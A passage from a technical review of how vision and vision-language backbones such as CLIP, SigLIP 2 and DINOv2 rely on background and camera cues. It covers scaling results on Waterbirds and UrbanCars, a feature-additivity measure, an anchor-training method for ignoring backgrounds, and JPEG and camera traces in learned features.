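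Setlur and colleagues were less hopeful about zero-shot classification. They compared CLIP models of three sizes with different pretraining data, and language models of up to 12 billion parameters on text tasks. Larger models and more data did not narrow the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Prompting the model to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 59.4% to 61.4%. When they asked about the background instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.6%, and the gap shrank with scale.

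They explain both results with a simplified model of image-text pretraining. Suppose some captions name the bird and others name the background. If nearly all waterbirds are on water, the captions "waterbird" and "water" appear with almost the same pictures, so the text encoder learns almost the same vector for both. If the bird is also harder to make out than the background, the image encoder gives the background more weight. A waterbird on land then matches "landbird" better than "waterbird", and more data with the same correlation doesn't help. The proof assumes linear encoders and a pretraining set with the same correlation as the benchmark. Real web collections may have that correlation only in part.

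Larger backbones did produce better features, in that linear classifiers trained on them with Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy. Because CLIP recognises backgrounds well, Setlur and colleagues also used it to label them, then ran Group DRO on the resulting groups. This reached 91.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 93.2% using human labels.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, from July 2026, tested zero-shot classification on a much larger set of 194 public image-text models from 16 families, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and 13 million to 12.8 billion training pairs. It used CelebA to test one misleading cue (gender) and UrbanCars to test two (the scene and a second object). The first two rows below are rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The last row compares models that differ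 only in size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of the UrbanCars results. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 31%, 74% and 86% in the worst UrbanCars group. Larger models were more accurate mainly where context helped. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where both context cues agreed with the car, and 0.16 where both disagreed.

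The average fall of 4.2 points in worst-group accuracy is weak evidence that larger models do worse. It comes from 26 overlapping comparisons within only 11 sets of matched models, and the individual changes range from −48 to +35 points. Even if the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be about 4.8 points. The results do show that using a larger model does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. In all five matched sets of SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models, moving from the base to the large size lowered it by 10 to 48 points.

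Training data looks more promising, but much of its correlation with accuracy may come from very small collections. Models trained on unfiltered web collections of 13 million, 128 million, 1 billion and 12.8 billion pairs averaged 21%, 41%, 62% and 61% on UrbanCars, with no gain beyond a billion. The study's figure of up to 25 points for curation, the selection of better image-text pairs, comes from comparing an average of 78.7% for one curated collection with 54.1% for an unfiltered one of similar size. Those are two extremes, and the models trained on them differed in design. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered collections of a billion pairs both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, though on CelebA the filtered collection led by 81% to 53%. When model family, image resolution and patch size were held fixed, curated and larger collections still tended to do better.

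Linear probes show a larger benefit from scale. Rammohan and colleagues found that the score on Waterbirds rose from 72.7% with the smallest DINOv2 backbone (21 million parameters) to 92.8% with the largest (1.1 billion). Because the benchmark contains labelling errors, a classifier that recognized every bird would score about the same as the largest backbone. On a hard version of Spawrious, the score rose from 25.0% to only 52.4%, so even the largest backbone had not solved the problem. *From What to How* (2025) likewise found that larger CLIP models were better at distinguishing pictures of an object from pictures that contain only the things that usually appear with it.

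The larger self-supervised backbones were worse at finding the object. In DINOv3, 76.7% of the smallest model's attention on Waterbirds fell inside the box around the bird, against 57.7% for the largest. Rammohan and colleagues therefore used a small DINOv2 model to choose where to crop and the giant one to extract features from the crops. Worst-group accuracy rose to 95.3% on Waterbirds and 64.6% on the hard Spawrious task. But on a new test with eight kinds of animal, cropping lowered worst-class accuracy from 75.9% to 70.8%. It also did 10.6 points worse on Waterbirds pictures with the bird off-centre.

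### How strongly features record the background

Zaazou and Thomas measured how a backbone combines an object with its surroundings. They cut objects out of everyday photographs and pasted them onto unrelated scenes. The backbone then produced a feature vector for the object alone (v_a), the scene alone (v_b) and the composite (v_ab), each rescaled to length 1. The additivity score is the cosine similarity between the composite's vector and the sum of the other two:

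$$S = \frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\|v_{ab}\|\,\|v_a+v_b\|}.$$

A score of 1 means the composite's features point in the same direction as the sum. The averages below cover 300,000 composites and base-size backbones. MAE is a self-supervised backbone that learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

| SigLIP 2 | CLIP | Supervised, ImageNet-21K | MAE | Supervised, ImageNet-1K | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
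| 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

In SigLIP 2, a lake adds about the same vector to an image's embedding whatever is in front of it. Zaazou and Thomas suggest that this strong background component may account for the errors of image-text models. Similarly, in the text encoders, the vector for a prompt that names both a bird and a swamp is close to the sum of the vectors for a bird prompt and a swamp prompt.

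If v_a and v_b are perpendicular, a backbone that gives them equal weight scores 1, and one that ignores the background completely still scores 0.71. So a low score like DINOv2's could mean that the backbone mostly ignores the background, or that it mixes object and background in a way no sum can describe.

A backbone can also get a high additivity score because it gives all images similar features. Three unrelated images whose vectors have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.7 would score 0.76. Zaazou and Thomas note that natural images occupy a narrow cone of these feature spaces, so backbones may score differently partly because their cones differ in width. Scoring composites against the wrong scenes would show how large this effect is. Additivity also does not predict reliance well, since SigLIP 2 scores higher than CLIP, but SigLIP 2's linear probe did better than CLIP's on Waterbirds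 at 95% correlation.

### Training a backbone to ignore the background

Additivity suggests a remedy. If an image's features are roughly an object part plus a background part, then averaging one object's features over K random backgrounds gives

$$a \approx v_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background}}^{(k)}.$$

As K grows, the second term approaches the average of all backgrounds, which is the same for every object and so carries no information about the label. The remaining variance due to the particular backgrounds falls in proportion to 1/K.

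For Waterbirds, Zaazou and Thomas applied this as follows:

1. Cut a bird out of its photograph and paste it onto 10 random scenes.
2. Compute the features of the 10 pictures with a frozen copy of the backbone, average them and rescale the result to length 1. They call this vector the anchor.
3. Paste the same bird onto further random scenes, and train a second copy of the backbone, with its weights free to change, to reproduce the anchor. The loss for a picture x is

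$$\ell = 1 - \frac{f(x)\cdot a}{\|f(x)\|\,\|a\|}.$$

4. After repeating this for about 5,000 birds and 30 passes, freeze the new backbone and fit an ordinary linear probe to the biased Waterbirds images.

In step 3, every picture of the same bird has the same target, so the backbone can reduce the loss only by ignoring the differences between the pictures. The control is another copy of the backbone, trained on the same composites with the same amount of computation, but with the usual classification loss and the labels "waterbird" and "landbird". The table gives worst-group accuracy.

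| Linear classifier on frozen features | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original backbone | 67.4% | 21.9% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Control | 88.3% | 76.8% | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| Anchor training | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.2% | – | 91.3% | – |

Anchor training did about as well at 100% correlation as at 95%. Deep Feature Reweighting has no score at 100% because it needs minority images.

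The control accounts for most of the improvement. For SigLIP 2 at 100% correlation, the control gained 55 points over the original backbone, and the anchors added 16 more. How much the anchors add depends on the starting weights. Across four sets of CLIP weights, the control scored 64% to 87%, while anchor training scored 91% to 92%.

The result at 100% also needs a qualification, because the method replaces minority photographs with artificial ones. The labelled Waterbirds images contain no waterbirds on land, but the composites contain many, in places such as attics and rainforests.

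Averaging over backgrounds matters less on Waterbirds than the theory suggests. Worst-group accuracy was 87.1% with an anchor from a single background and 92.1% with 16 backgrounds. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two random vectors, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, it was still 90.2%. But on natural photographs of two other pairs of birds, that same backbone had worst-group accuracies of 11.7% and 7.1%. The original anchors evidently preserve what the backbone knows about individual birds, and testing only on Waterbirds would not have shown that the random vectors damage it.

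Zero-shot accuracy improved much less. SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy rose from 50.9% to 59.1%, even though the measured effect of swapping backgrounds on its features fell by over 90%. Low zero-shot scores can therefore have causes other than the background, such as a text vector for "waterbird" that matches many waterbird images poorly. Such causes may also affect the zero-shot results on scale.

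The improvement also depends on keeping the backbone frozen. When Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned the whole network on the biased Waterbirds images after anchor training, worst-group accuracy fell sharply. They advise developers to use the backbone only as a fixed source of features.

### What the method requires and what it costs

Someone has to supply cut-out objects, although the outlines can be rough. With CLIP at 100% correlation, exact outlines gave 91.6% accuracy, outlines that included some of the old background gave 89.9%, and outlines that removed the bird's edges gave 90.5%. Plain rectangles gave 82.5%. Using fifty birds kept accuracy within 3% of the full result, provided that each bird appeared on at least 16 backgrounds.

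Anchor training also requires a cue that a person or program can separate from the object. Zaazou and Thomas acknowledge that it would not work on CelebA, where the hair and the cues to gender belong to the same person. It can, however, remove the link between a person and a place. In composites that showed men on building sites and women in kitchens, anchor training raised a SigLIP 2 probe's worst-group accuracy from 9.3% to 75.3% at 100% correlation. The control reached 63.5% at that level and matched anchor training at 95% correlation.

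The Waterbirds result makes the method look better than it is, because the backbone was trained on birds from CUB and scenes from Places, the collections used to build the benchmark. Zaazou and Thomas removed every bird that appears in the validation or test set. That leaves almost exactly the 4,795 birds of the Waterbirds training set, so the backbone was trained on the benchmark's own training birds, pasted onto scenes in a similar way. They don't describe a similar check for the scenes.

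The new backbone was also much worse at recognizing places. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 93% to 0% on classrooms, from 92% to 1% on canyons and from 81% to 1% on the ocean, though only from 93% to 81% on igloos. The new backbone is therefore a poor choice for any task in which the surroundings matter. Its features may still contain some information about the scene, because zero-shot classification tests only whether they still match the text. A linear probe trained to predict the background would be a stricter test.

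### Results on natural photographs

Ordinary photographs are a better test of the method's usefulness than composites. Zaazou and Thomas used two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal. In the training pictures, each bird appeared against only one kind of background, and most test pictures reversed the pairing. The backbones had been trained on the same composites as before. Anchor training raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original backbones for both pairs, and it also clearly beat the control. Even zero-shot, SigLIP 2 improved from 36.3% to 56.7% on bramblings and bulbuls.

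This improvement may not come entirely from ignoring backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal mainly to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) classified the animals with a method that isolates objects from their surroundings. For some CLIP models, this hardly changed the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds, which stayed at about 10% for one and 6% for another. A probe trained on one kind of photograph may therefore have learned the typical distance or pose along with the background.

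A second test uses vehicles from NICO++. Zaazou and Thomas trained CLIP on composites of cars, buses, aeroplanes, boats, trains and bicycles, leaving out trucks and motorbikes. They then fitted probes to photographs in which, for example, every car was on grass and every truck on water. Worst-group accuracy for cars and trucks was 30 points higher than with the original CLIP features. Because the composites included no trucks, this is the best evidence that the backbone learned something more general than how to recognise the objects in them. However, the training used about 80,000 cut-out vehicles, and the test covers only pairs of vehicles.

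### Traces of the camera

Some cues come from how an image was taken and processed rather than from what it shows. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) showed in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that the similarity between two images' features depends partly on which camera took them and how software compressed them. These traces are patterns in the pixels that people can hardly see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (August 2026) investigated where backbones learn to record them in *Invisible Shortcuts*.

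Linear probes on frozen features predicted the camera's make, the exposure and the JPEG compression settings well above chance. To test whether this information also affects recognition, Stojnić and colleagues classified ImageNet pictures by the classes of the most similar training pictures. They compressed the training pictures so that either the right class or the wrong classes shared the test picture's JPEG settings, and measured how much accuracy changed. They ran a similar test with photographs from phones and digital cameras. Both the JPEG settings and the type of camera interfered with recognition.

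Pretrained backbones are probably sensitive to traces of camera and JPEG settings because these settings are spuriously correlated with image content in the pretraining data. In a large web collection, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. ImageNet classes also differ slightly in their JPEG settings. This association is stronger in the larger ImageNet-21K than in ImageNet-1K (0.067 against 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1), and backbones trained on ImageNet-21K were more sensitive to the traces. The two collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the correlation causes the sensitivity.

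Controlled experiments are more convincing. Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied how many of its images used that setting. As the correlation grew stronger, the trained network's features predicted the setting better, and the setting interfered more with recognition. With no correlation, prediction was close to chance. They also trained CLIP-style models on three subsets of 6.4 million web images with weak, natural or strong links between subject and camera settings. Stronger links again caused more interference, but the features' ability to predict the camera settings followed no clear pattern.

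DINOv2 and related models are less sensitive to camera and compression, but they are still affected. They learn without labels or captions, and DINOv2's training includes random colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale. Adding those three alterations to ordinary ImageNet training greatly reduced a network's sensitivity to camera and compression.

A developer can also reduce a backbone's sensitivity to these cues after pretraining. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to the frozen features and trained it against a classifier that predicted the JPEG settings, while keeping the features close to the originals. This reduced sensitivity to JPEG settings and to traces it had not targeted, such as those of the camera model, without lowering ordinary accuracy. On UrbanCars, by contrast, suppressing one cue had increased reliance on the other. The difference may arise because camera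 and compression traces involve similar fine patterns in the pixels. The layer often improved accuracy on sketches, artistic renderings and damaged versions of ImageNet pictures, especially for the more sensitive backbones, but it sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

Anchor training would probably leave these traces in place, because a cut-out bird carries some of its own camera's pattern onto every new background.
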